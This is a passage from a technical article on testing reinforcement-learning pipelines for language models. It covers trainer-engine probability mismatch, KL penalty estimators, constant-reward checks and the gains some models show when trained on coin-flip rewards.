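Other results are less alarming. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps from another pair of matched programs. This is consistent with the VeXact result, since the vLLM run there looked healthy for 280 steps. A run by Marek and Ryabinin is harder to reconcile with VeXact. They trained a closely related 30-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with a mildly quantised sampler (one that stores its numbers in fewer bits), and the run stayed stable without any correction. The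 training data and settings differed, so the same average gap may ruin one run without harming another.

### Recomputing the old probabilities or passing them on

verl's decoupled mode recomputes the old probabilities, and its bypass mode takes them from the engine's record. Each choice hides something.

With recomputation, the mismatch no longer appears in the ratio or in any KL calculated from it. In the VeXact study's GRPO runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, recovered partly, and was near zero after step 1,665. For the first 700 steps, both KL estimators, k1 and k3, stayed nearly flat and close to their values in the VeXact run, so the policy updates would have looked small and safe on a KL chart.

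The loss was already distorted during this period. The researchers calculated −(ρ − 1)Â, the part of each token's loss that depends on the ratio, once with the recomputed denominator and once with the engine's. The two values agreed under VeXact, but under vLLM they differed in a way that depended on the sign of the advantage, with a larger shift for tokens with negative advantages. An average over all tokens can hide this bias, so it helps to plot tokens with positive and negative advantages separately.

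In bypass mode, clipping acts on the mismatch as well as on changes in the policy. Jiang cites a run by the company Fireworks in which the KL between trainer and engine was about 0.013. Clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with matched programs clipped no tokens and stayed stable. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes the same problem, "phantom" clipping caused by a difference in precision. It occurred in a test that only rewarded short answers and should have converged within a few steps.

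Bypass mode also can't correct the gradient, which still comes from the trainer's version of the policy. An update can therefore raise a token's probability in the trainer without raising it in the engine. In the VeXact study, the bypass run's reward fell to about 0.4 without a comparable spike in its loss. A test of the direction of the run's updates, covered in a later section, supports this explanation.

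For diagnosis, it is better to log three log-probabilities per token: the one the engine recorded, the trainer's at the old weights, and the trainer's at the current weights. Computing the second takes an extra pass, but the trainer can then use either of the first two as the denominator in the loss and keep the other.

### Separating rounding from stale weights

With those three values, a tester can track the update ratio and the mismatch ratio separately. The logarithm of the update ratio is the policy lag, which arises because the weights have changed since the engine received its copy. The logarithm of the mismatch ratio, δ, is the numerical gap.

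Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the numerical gap and the lag through short runs on an arithmetic puzzle. The numerical gap hardly changed, staying near 0.02 per token for an 8-bit engine and below 0.001 for a BF16 engine. When they left the engine with its initial weights, the lag grew by two orders of magnitude within 40 steps.

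The two parts need different corrections. Importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio between the trainer's probability and the engine's, usually with a cap. Score centering, introduced by Marek and Ryabinin, subtracts the gradient of the log-probability averaged over the engine's distribution. This average would be zero if the two programs agreed. Li and colleagues compared each result with a run whose sampler was up to date and unquantised. The figures below give the KL to that run after 40 steps, divided by the KL between two independent runs with such a sampler, so a value near 1 is as good as a repeat run.

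| Correction | 8-bit engine | Engine with stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 345 |
| Importance sampling | 0.74 | 4.5 |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 31.7 |
| Both | 1.11 | 2.1 |

Either correction handles a constant numerical gap. Stale weights are worse because the error compounds. A biased update moves the policy further from the engine's copy, which makes the next update more biased. Importance sampling interrupts this only while the ratios stay fairly even. Li and colleagues measure that with the effective sample size, which is one divided by the average squared ratio and is roughly the fraction of the batch that still contributes to the update. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below one half at step 11, and from that step the run drifted away from correct training. They recommend copying fresh weights to the engine at that point. The statistic that verl logs is the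 average squared ratio minus one, which equals 1 when the effective sample size is one half.

### Setting a tolerance

NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, a guide for its NeMo RL library, averages exp(|δ|) over the sampled tokens. A perfect match gives 1.0, and the absolute value prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. The guide recommends investigating any result above 1.05 when both engines use the same precision. Its sample results lie between 1.01 and 1.04.

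A threshold of 1.05 is useful for catching gross errors, but it misses many faults. Suppose a fault puts a log-probability gap of 2 on the first token of every answer, while every other token contributes a value of 1.005 to the average. With 100-token answers, the average is 1.069 and the check fails. With 1,000-token answers, the same fault gives an average of 1.011 and the check passes. A constant gap of 0.04 on every token also passes, though it adds up to 40 over 1,000 tokens.

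A baseline measured on the same model with the same engines is more informative than a universal threshold. It should come from a setup that has trained successfully, or from a careful comparison before the first run, with the precision, division across GPUs and sampling temperature that training will use. NVIDIA suggests comparing answers of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens at batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32, with about ten repeats. A dense model's baseline is a poor guide for a mixture of experts, because a largest gap of 5 would be extraordinary in a dense model but might be ordinary in a mixture of experts.

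The baseline should include the mean, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the share of gaps above a fixed size such as 0.5, and the maximum. The maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, so it is comparable only between batches of similar size. Grouping the gaps by token probability also helps, because the policy's growing confidence can otherwise hide a growing error.

The same figures should be tracked throughout training. NVIDIA accepts occasional spikes if the average soon returns to about 1.0, but it does not accept an upward trend. Even so, some of its runs with abnormal readings still had normal rewards. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before every collapse they observed and stayed bounded in stable runs. In the collapsing runs, some tokens eventually had a probability near 1 in one engine and near 0 in the other.

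### How a bug differs from rounding noise

The crudest bugs move the ratio far from one. NVIDIA notes that if the software reshapes or reorders weights incorrectly on their way to the engine, the generated text tends to be very wrong. Detecting smaller faults requires looking at the pattern of deviations from one.

Rounding errors go in both directions, so their signed average should be close to zero, though not exactly zero. Over tokens that the engine sampled, the average of δ is minus the KL from engine to trainer. For small gaps, this KL is about half the average squared gap, so a typical gap of 0.02 gives an average δ of about −0.0002. A signed average of −0.02 would be a hundred times larger than rounding noise explains, and would suggest that the recorded probabilities don't belong to the distribution that produced the tokens. The rounded latents in verl-omni caused this kind of one-sided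 error.

Top-p sampling can do the same in text. With a setting of 0.95, the engine keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. If it records the rescaled probabilities while the trainer uses the full distribution, every gap lies between −0.051 and 0, apart from rounding. NVIDIA's average would almost always pass, but a plot of the signed gaps would show the fault. If the engine records the probabilities from before rescaling, the gaps vanish and this comparison can't detect the fault, so the tester has to check the sampling settings directly.

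Real bugs also tend to depend on context. One of NVIDIA's diagnostic scripts generates text, appends it to the prompt and generates again, as an agent does over several turns. In vLLM 0.14.0, the first request was fine, but 2,047 of 2,048 log-probabilities in the second were not valid numbers because the engine had reused corrupted intermediate results. A baseline from single-turn answers would have missed this. Plotting the gap by position and by turn can expose such faults and tokens that changed when software re-encoded them.

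A gap that grows during training is the hardest pattern to interpret. It can grow because the engine fails to receive some of the weights after each step, so its old copies fall further behind the trainer's. But rounding alone can produce similar growth in a run heading for collapse. To distinguish the two, the tester can save the trainer's weights, load them into a fresh engine and score the same tokens again. If the gap shrinks to its baseline, the fault is in the copying. If it stays large, the cause is the calculation or a conversion error that affects every load.

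### The dispute over the remedy

Qi and colleagues recommend using FP16 in both programs and report more stable training across several algorithms, including on a mixture-of-experts model. They don't claim that it suits every model, since very large ones may exceed the format's range. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* found almost no benefit on three mixture-of-experts models. On the first, average test accuracy was 31.02% with FP16 and 30.99% without any correction, and the other two gained less than 0.3 points. FP16 doesn't ensure that both programs select the same experts. Qi and colleagues also combined FP16 with importance sampling in their mixture-of-experts runs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

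Among the corrections, Li and Liu (2025) prefer a capped ratio for the whole answer. They show that the possible bias of token-level correction grows with the square of the answer's length, and consider it intolerable when the mismatch comes from expert choice or from different engines. An uncapped whole-answer ratio has no bias, but its variance can grow exponentially with length. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, however, a token-level method with a cap that tightens as the token's probability rises did best, reaching 34.78% on the first model, against 32.28% for the capped whole-answer ratio. In the VeXact experiments, capping token ratios and also discarding answers with a large total mismatch came closest to the run without mismatch.

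Marek and Ryabinin consider it impractical to remove the mismatch completely because doing so slows sampling. That slowdown has become smaller. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes checking every kernel call in the forward pass to make two programs agree bit for bit, and Jiang reports that matched programs made each training step 25% longer. A team that won't accept this slowdown for a full run can still use a matched engine for a short test. The tolerance is then zero, and any difference in the calculations that the matching covers is a fault.

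## What should happen when every answer earns the same reward?

In a constant-reward run, the tester replaces the reward function with one that returns the same number, such as 1, for every answer, and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Since good and bad answers earn the same reward, a correct pipeline should learn nothing from it.

With a group baseline, equal rewards give a zero gradient in every batch, not just on average. Four rewards of 1 have a mean of 1, so all four advantages are zero, and so are all 400 token weights in the running example. A tester can save the model's weights, run ten updates and expect every bit to be unchanged. The gradient has to be exactly zero because Adam rescales small gradients. On the first step, a gradient of one millionth moves a weight 99% as far as a gradient of 1 would.

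Ordinary training contains many groups in which every answer earns the same reward. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with 16 answers per prompt, 18.5% of groups are entirely wrong at a 10% success rate, and 2.8% at a 20% success rate. A tester can pick these groups out of any run and confirm that their token weights are zero. Some trainers discard them first, as DAPO does according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. That filter has to be off in a constant-reward run because it would discard all the data.

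The run can't detect a reversed sign, a wrong scale or a wrong mask, because the advantages are all zero and multiplying them by anything still gives zero. It also can't detect rewards placed in the wrong group, since all groups have the same reward. Giving each prompt its own constant reward can expose these grouping errors. Suppose every answer to one question earns 1 and every answer to the next earns 5. Correct grouping still gives advantages of zero, but if the code splits its list of rewards in the wrong place, one group may contain 1, 1, 1 and 5, which gives advantages of −0.577 for the first three answers and 1.732 for the last.

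### What else can move the weights

If the weights do change, something other than the reward moved them.

| Possible source | How to switch it off |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | Set β to zero, whether the penalty is in the loss or in the reward |
| Entropy bonus, which favours more varied output | Set its coefficient to zero |
| Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step | Set it to zero |
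| Leftover optimiser state | Start with a fresh optimiser |
| Extra reward terms, such as a length penalty | Remove them, or overwrite the total reward with the constant |
| Load-balancing loss in a mixture of experts | Set its coefficient to zero |

The easiest approach is to switch off every other term, confirm that the weights don't change, and then restore the terms one at a time. If the weights change while those terms are off, the cause is a bug. Restoring the terms also guards against a false pass, because the weights would also stay unchanged if the optimiser never ran.

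Adam can keep changing the weights after new gradients become zero, because it uses a running average of past gradients that by default shrinks by a tenth per step. A run resumed from a checkpoint therefore keeps moving the weights, in total by about nine times the length of its last step. Weight decay, however, can have no effect. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 10⁻⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1.

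An entropy bonus alone can raise a benchmark score by a surprising amount. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) removed the reward part of the loss while training a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on a single problem. Before this training, the model scored 36.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark. It scored 63.4% after 20 steps with only the entropy term, and 39.0% with only weight decay and a KL penalty. A rising benchmark score in a constant-reward run therefore doesn't prove that reward information is leaking in.

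In the same experiment, a run with every loss term removed scored 39.8%. The weights can't have changed, so the gain of 3.8 points probably comes from noise and from reporting the best checkpoint on each benchmark. Comparing the weights directly avoids this problem.

### When the standard deviation is almost zero

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a rounding error into a full-sized advantage. A reward of 1 avoids this because sums of ones are exact, but 0.1 has no exact binary form. Adding ten rewards of 0.1 one after another in 32-bit arithmetic gives 1.0000001, so the computed mean is about 7 billionths higher than each reward. If the code uses that mean to compute the standard deviation, the result is also about 7 billionths, and all ten answers get an advantage of −1.

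Most code adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. A constant of 10⁻⁴ reduces the advantage to −0.00007, but with 10⁻⁸ it is still −0.43. A filter that discards only groups with a standard deviation of exactly zero would keep this group. GPUs add numbers in varying orders, so the error may appear at one group size and not at another. The test is worth running at the group size used in training, first with rewards of 1 and then with a number that binary floating point can't represent exactly, such as 0.1.

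Tiny real differences in reward cause the same problem. If a reward model gives two answers 0.700 and 0.701, their advantages are about −1 and 1, as they would be for rewards of 0 and 1. Cesista (2025) points out in *GRPO might not be the best choice for multi-task RL training* that very different sets of rewards can produce identical advantages. Cesista considers this harmless when the only reward comes from one verifier at the end, but a problem for agents that complete several tasks in one run. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which removes the amplification.

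### Without a baseline, the zero is only an average

Plain REINFORCE multiplies the gradient by the raw reward. With a constant reward of 1, each update makes whatever the policy has just written more likely. These changes cancel on average, because probabilities always add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}[\nabla\log p_v]=\sum_v p_v\,\nabla\log p_v=\nabla\sum_v p_v=0$$

Take a policy with two possible answers, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and let z be the log-odds of A. Raising z increases the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.2 and changes that of B at a rate of −0.8. The expected gradient is

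$$0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$$

The average gradient over a single batch is rarely zero. If a share f of the sampled answers are A, it is f − 0.8. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) derives the extreme cases for a two-answer model of this kind. The gradient is 0.2 when every answer in the group is A and −0.8 when every answer is B. Subtracting the group's mean reward makes both gradients exactly zero.

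This noise can disturb training even though it averages out. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies tasks in which the reward drops abruptly to zero. In one set of REINFORCE runs without a baseline, the reward repeatedly dropped from a high level, and adding a baseline made this much rarer. In a separate test, the reward stayed high throughout, both with and without a baseline.

Now suppose the rollout engine samples A with probability 0.78, because of rounding or stale weights, while the trainer still computes 0.8. The expected gradient becomes

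$$0.78\times0.2-0.22\times0.8=-0.02$$

This average is a steady drift that lowers the trainer's probability of A, and more samples won't remove it. With a group baseline, the drift would not show up in the constant-reward run because every advantage is zero. Without one, the drift is measurable but small compared with the noise. The gradient from one sample has a standard deviation of 0.41, so it takes about 7,000 samples to put a drift of 0.02 four standard errors from zero.

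### Separating drift from the reward signal

Marek and Ryabinin begin their derivation of score centering with this constant-reward case. At a given point in an answer, let q be the sampler's distribution over the next token, s the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the sampled token, and R the reward. The expected update then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

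The signal is a covariance that depends on which tokens led to which rewards, while the drift depends on the rewards only through their average. When every answer earns the same reward, the covariance is zero, so a run without a baseline measures only the drift.

Li and colleagues show that this drift acts like a loss term that penalises the KL from sampler to trainer, weighted by the average reward. A constant reward of 1 pulls the trainer towards the sampler, which here moves the probability of A from 0.8 towards 0.78, and a constant reward of −1 pushes the trainer away. The pull would stop at 0.78 if the sampler never changed, but the engine receives a new copy of the trainer's weights after each update. If every copy puts A about 0.02 too low, the probability of A keeps falling.

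Real training with a group baseline still drifts, because the advantages add up to zero over the group but not at each point in an answer. The expected advantage is positive after a promising first half and negative after a mistake. A pipeline with a group baseline can therefore pass the constant-reward run and still drift once the rewards vary. Marek and Ryabinin tested the baseline's effect by adding a fixed random offset to the sampler's weights and comparing three ways of assigning rewards. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with group-centered rewards. This fits their account, because centering shrinks the average reward that multiplies the drift.

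Running without a baseline also tests whether a correction for mismatch works. In the example, score centering subtracts −0.02 from each sampled gradient, which changes the two values to 0.22 and −0.78. The average gradient is then 0.78 × 0.22 − 0.22 × 0.78 = 0. Importance sampling also gives an average of zero, unless its cap applies to rare tokens and brings back part of the drift. If a constant reward still produces a consistently nonzero average gradient with either correction on, the tester should look for a bug or a cap that applies too often.

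How much drift matters in practice is less settled. With a very coarsely quantised sampler, Marek and Ryabinin's 30-billion-parameter model reached 30% training accuracy with score centering, 12% with capped importance sampling and under 5% with every other method. *s$^3$* (2026), a training system for groups of cooperating agents, adopted score centering on the grounds that masking extreme ratios is not enough to prevent drift. But removing drift is not always enough either, as score centering with stale weights reached only 12.2% accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiments, against 46.5% for correct training.

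Drift can even help. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) added a constant of 0.15 to the advantages while training with a noisy sampler. If the sampler and trainer agreed, this constant would not change the expected update. With the noisy sampler, it lowered the KL on held-out data, which distillation tries to reduce, by 6.5% after 200 steps compared with a standard run. The same noise without the constant had almost no effect. Adding a constant to the advantages therefore changes the training method whenever the sampler and trainer differ.

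### A constant per step rewards length

The argument so far applies when the constant is added once per answer. A constant added for every token or turn gives longer answers a larger total reward, and a group baseline doesn't cancel the difference. Suppose four answers have 50, 100, 100 and 150 tokens, and each token earns 0.01. The rewards are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, and GRPO gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A reward of 0.001 per token would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If answers get steadily longer in a run where the reward should be constant, a per-token or per-turn reward is a likely cause.

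RL researchers encountered this problem earlier and called it survival bias. In a method called GAIL, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more for actions that look like the expert's. One common version of this reward is always positive, while the agent earns zero after an episode ends. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) replaced the classifier with an untrained one that output 0.5 for everything, so every step earned the same 0.69. They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright. Even without demonstrations, the agent scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score, because staying up longer earned more reward.

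When the goal is to finish quickly, the same constant does harm because an agent can earn more by going in circles than by completing the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this could happen even with an ideal classifier that rewards only expert actions. A negative constant encourages the agent to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that stopping no longer counts as zero by default.

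A constant added to the reward can interfere with PPO even when it doesn't change which policy is best. PPO's baseline network first has to learn the constant, so the early advantages aren't zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant of 1 per step adds up to 100 over a long episode. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found that such shifts cause large errors in the baseline network and make learning highly ineffective. In a standard PPO implementation, one limit on gradient size covers both the baseline and the policy, so these errors also shrink the policy's updates. The researchers had to separate the two networks and their limits. A PPO check should therefore test whether the advantages approach zero as the baseline network learns, since the policy may move in the meantime.

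### Testing the KL penalty alone

A constant reward with a group baseline can be used to test the KL penalty in a GRPO loss alone, because with all the other terms off, only the penalty can move the weights. The policy has to start away from the reference model so that there is a KL to reduce. The tester can start from a later checkpoint, keep the original model as the reference and check that the KL between the policy and the reference falls, as it should if the penalty works.

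If the code adds the penalty to the reward before dividing by the standard deviation, β cancels out, because it multiplies both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation. The KL then falls at nearly the same speed for any β, so the test can check the penalty's strength only without the division.

A chart can show the correct KL while the penalty does nothing. The KL depends on the policy in two ways, through the answers it samples and through the probabilities it gives them. If K̂ is an estimate of the KL from a sampled answer, the full gradient is

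$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}[\hat K]=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}[\nabla\hat K]+\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}[\hat K\,\nabla\log\pi(o)]$$

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, because backpropagation can't pass through sampling. Putting it in the reward gives only the second. Whether that one term is enough depends on the estimator.

For k1, the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, the first term is the average of ∇log π. This average doesn't depend on the reference and is zero, as in the constant-reward calculation. The second term is therefore the whole gradient, so k1 works in the reward but not in the loss.

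For the other cases, suppose the two-answer policy still gives A a probability of 0.8, while the reference gives A and B 0.5 each. The KL is 0.193 and its true gradient is 0.222. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient brings the policy back towards the reference. The table also includes k2, which is half the square of k1. The multipliers scale the gradient of each answer's log-probability.

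| Penalty | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.222 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.222 |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.375 | −1.5 | 0.300 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.095 | 0.584 | −0.078 |

GRPO's version of the penalty moves the policy toward the reference, but it follows the gradient of a different quantity, the KL from the reference to the policy. With k3 in the reward, the expected gradient is negative, so the penalty moves this policy further from the reference.

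In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) ran the isolated test on policies with 100 possible actions, starting away from the reference. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose, probably because the noise made the policy drift. With k3 in the loss, it fell, but more slowly than with a correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL alone. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly.

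Full training runs show similar differences. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with k1 in the loss and a very high β of 0.5. The run was nearly indistinguishable from one without a penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that k1 in the loss made training unstable at some values of β, and that k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value tried. GRPO's choice, k3 in the loss, was stable, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At a β of 0.05, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with k1 in the reward did better than one trained with k3 in the loss, by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain.

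The choice between k2 and k3 matters less when the policy stays close to the reference. If the reference gave A a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.5, the true gradient would be 0.0098 and GRPO's would be 0.0100. Tang and Munos found little difference between the two in ordinary reward training that started at the reference. The isolated test should therefore start well away from the reference. Even then, a falling KL shows only that the penalty has an effect and the right sign. To tell k2 from k3, the tester can compare the multipliers on a few tokens with the formulas.

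How fast the KL falls is another clue. An early token in an answer affects the KL of everything that follows, but penalties calculated token by token usually omit this effect. In Tang and Munos's experiment with the two language models, gradients that included it reduced the KL faster than the best token-level version. A slow fall in KL may therefore come from this common simplification rather than a bug.

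## What can a run on random rewards show?

In a random-reward run, the reward function ignores the answer and flips a coin, returning 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A constant reward makes every advantage zero, but coin flips produce advantages that look ordinary and are unrelated to answer quality. In the running example, flips of 1, 0, 1, 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If only one flip is heads, that answer gets an advantage of 1.732 and the others get −0.577. The true reward gives the same values, but here the 1.732 probably goes to a wrong answer. The gradient is zero only when all four flips agree, which happens one time in eight.

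In the one-parameter policy, the push on z for the batch with one right answer is a quarter of that answer's advantage. With the true reward, the push is 0.433. With coin flips, the push averages zero, because swapping heads and tails reverses every advantage, but its typical size is still 0.234. The weights therefore still move, but in a direction that varies randomly from batch to batch. If the pushes kept these sizes for 100 updates, they would add up to 43 with the true reward and typically to about 2.3, up or down, with coin flips.

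So the natural prediction is that the policy wanders without improving. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, give a formula for it. If a checker rewards a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

For a fair coin, both shares are 0.5, so J is zero. In the cited experiments on code generation, there was no learning at J = 0, as predicted. With some models, however, the prediction fails badly.

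### Large gains from coin flips

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps of GRPO, with 16 answers per question and no KL penalty. (Rulin Shao is not the Shao of *DeepSeekMath*.) The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Training with true rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, and training with rewards assigned by coin flip raised it by 21.4 points.

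Biased coins, with a 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 chance of heads, also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one group in 63 contains any reward, or roughly one group per batch of 64 questions. When the chance was zero, which makes the reward constant, training changed nothing.

A bug that completely scrambled the rewards could still raise this model's benchmark score by about 21 points, which would look like successful training.

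Other model families behaved more as expected. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with true rewards. Even the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to gain anything from random rewards.

Training on random rewards raised the share of the 7B model's answers that contained Python code from 65% to 95.6%. The model had no interpreter, so it predicted the code's output itself. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the shift toward code would have added about 10 points, nearly half of the gain. Forcing every answer to open with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised the score to 64.4% without any training.

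### Does clipping supply the signal?

Random rewards don't favour code, so something else must be favouring it. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping does. While a token's importance ratio is inside the clipping band, here 0.8 to 1.2, updates from positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above the band, clipping leaves only the updates that lower the token's probability, and below it, only those that raise it.

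This treats common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 never gets the downward correction, because the top of its band is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can pass, whereas a token with a probability of 0.02 gets it as soon as its probability passes 0.024. On this account, the policy's existing habits grow stronger over many steps. That helps only if the habits are good, which would explain why Qwen's maths models gain and others don't.

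Shao and colleagues tested this by training with and without clipping on several random seeds. Runs with clipping improved consistently. Runs without it had no meaningful gain on average, but they varied widely and some reached high accuracy. Two of the three methods for avoiding clipping changed the batch sizes so that each batch gave only one optimiser step. This also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, so the flat curves from those runs are weak evidence that clipping causes the gains. Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a conjecture in the 2025 version of the paper, but present it as the explanation in the February 2026 abstract.

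Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison on the same model with closely matched settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio alone doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because the unclipped part is noise that partly cancels over many updates, while a steady bias from clipping would accumulate. At a ratio of exactly 17, the bias would catch up with the noise after about 290 updates.

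The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence. They show that a gain doesn't require clipping, although clipping may still make one more likely. The policy doesn't have to become more predictable either. In Chen and colleagues' runs, output became more varied without clipping and less varied with it, and accuracy could rise in either case.

### Memorised answers or strong models?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test set. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test set, Qwen completed none. On this view, random rewards merely help the model retrieve answers it has memorised.

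They then trained the same Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic expressions. True rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains on five-step expressions that faded on ten-step ones. Shao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Coin-flip rewards added 10.2 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, but the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models.

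However, the fresh problems were also hard. The answers to the arithmetic expressions are often long decimals, which are nearly impossible to get exactly right. Chen and colleagues found that random-reward training also gave little improvement on old AIME problems, which Qwen may well have seen, and they attribute this to the difficulty of the questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network, but it treats questions as leaked if the model's answers change from wrong to right during training. A switch to a better answer format could also cause that change, so this selection assumes part of what the paper needs to prove.

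Chen and colleagues think the strength of the model matters more than memory. Suppose n of the G answers to a question are right. Before any division by the standard deviation, true rewards give the right answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. Coin flips give them zero on average, so the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. Random rewards should therefore do less damage to a model that already gets most questions right. In their experiments, an unclipped run on random rewards raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from a stronger reasoning model from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps. Its gradients exploded around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had no comparable gain.

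However, this account explains only why strong models lose less, not why they gain, since the right answers' average advantage is zero however strong the model is. The Llama result is also weaker evidence against the contamination account than it might seem, because Chen and colleagues themselves say that both the base model and the teacher of this Llama show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

### Two checkpoints, identical answers and coin flips

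In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the answers it is trained on. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pre-training and one after a further 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected data. Each checkpoint wrote answers to synthetic arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates. The two checkpoints in each pair saw the same answers with the same coin-flip rewards.

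| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best run's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 66.5 |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 43.5 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this difference, because the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both checkpoints. It may still explain why the source of the answers matters. Their account also describes training in which the model writes its own answers, and this experiment does not reproduce that.

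A single run can dominate these means. In the second row, one run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The effect in the last row is much broader, since the average without the best run is still 11.7 points.

The study also weakens the contamination explanation, since a model can't have memorised the answers to newly generated problems. But the model may still have been familiar with the type of problem, because the mid-training data included similar arithmetic questions and the training and test problems could share templates.

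The evidence against clipping is less direct, because clipping depends on the learner's own probabilities and so could affect two checkpoints differently even on identical answers. Mao and colleagues instead cite supervised fine-tuning with the numbers masked out, which involves no clipping and also worked best on the later checkpoints.

Their own explanation is that the prompt can bring out abilities that the model has but rarely uses, and that random updates sometimes make these abilities easier to use. To test the prompt's role, they trained a later checkpoint on questions made of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. They concede that the model may only be learning to produce answers more reliably.

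A gradient that averages zero can also change average accuracy, because the one-parameter policy's probability of a right answer is a curved function of z. Suppose that probability is 0.25 and a random step moves z up or down by 1. The probability becomes 0.475 or 0.109, which averages 0.292. Starting from 0.75, the same steps lower the average to 0.708, so random updates have no general tendency to help or harm.

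### How much of the gain is a low starting score?

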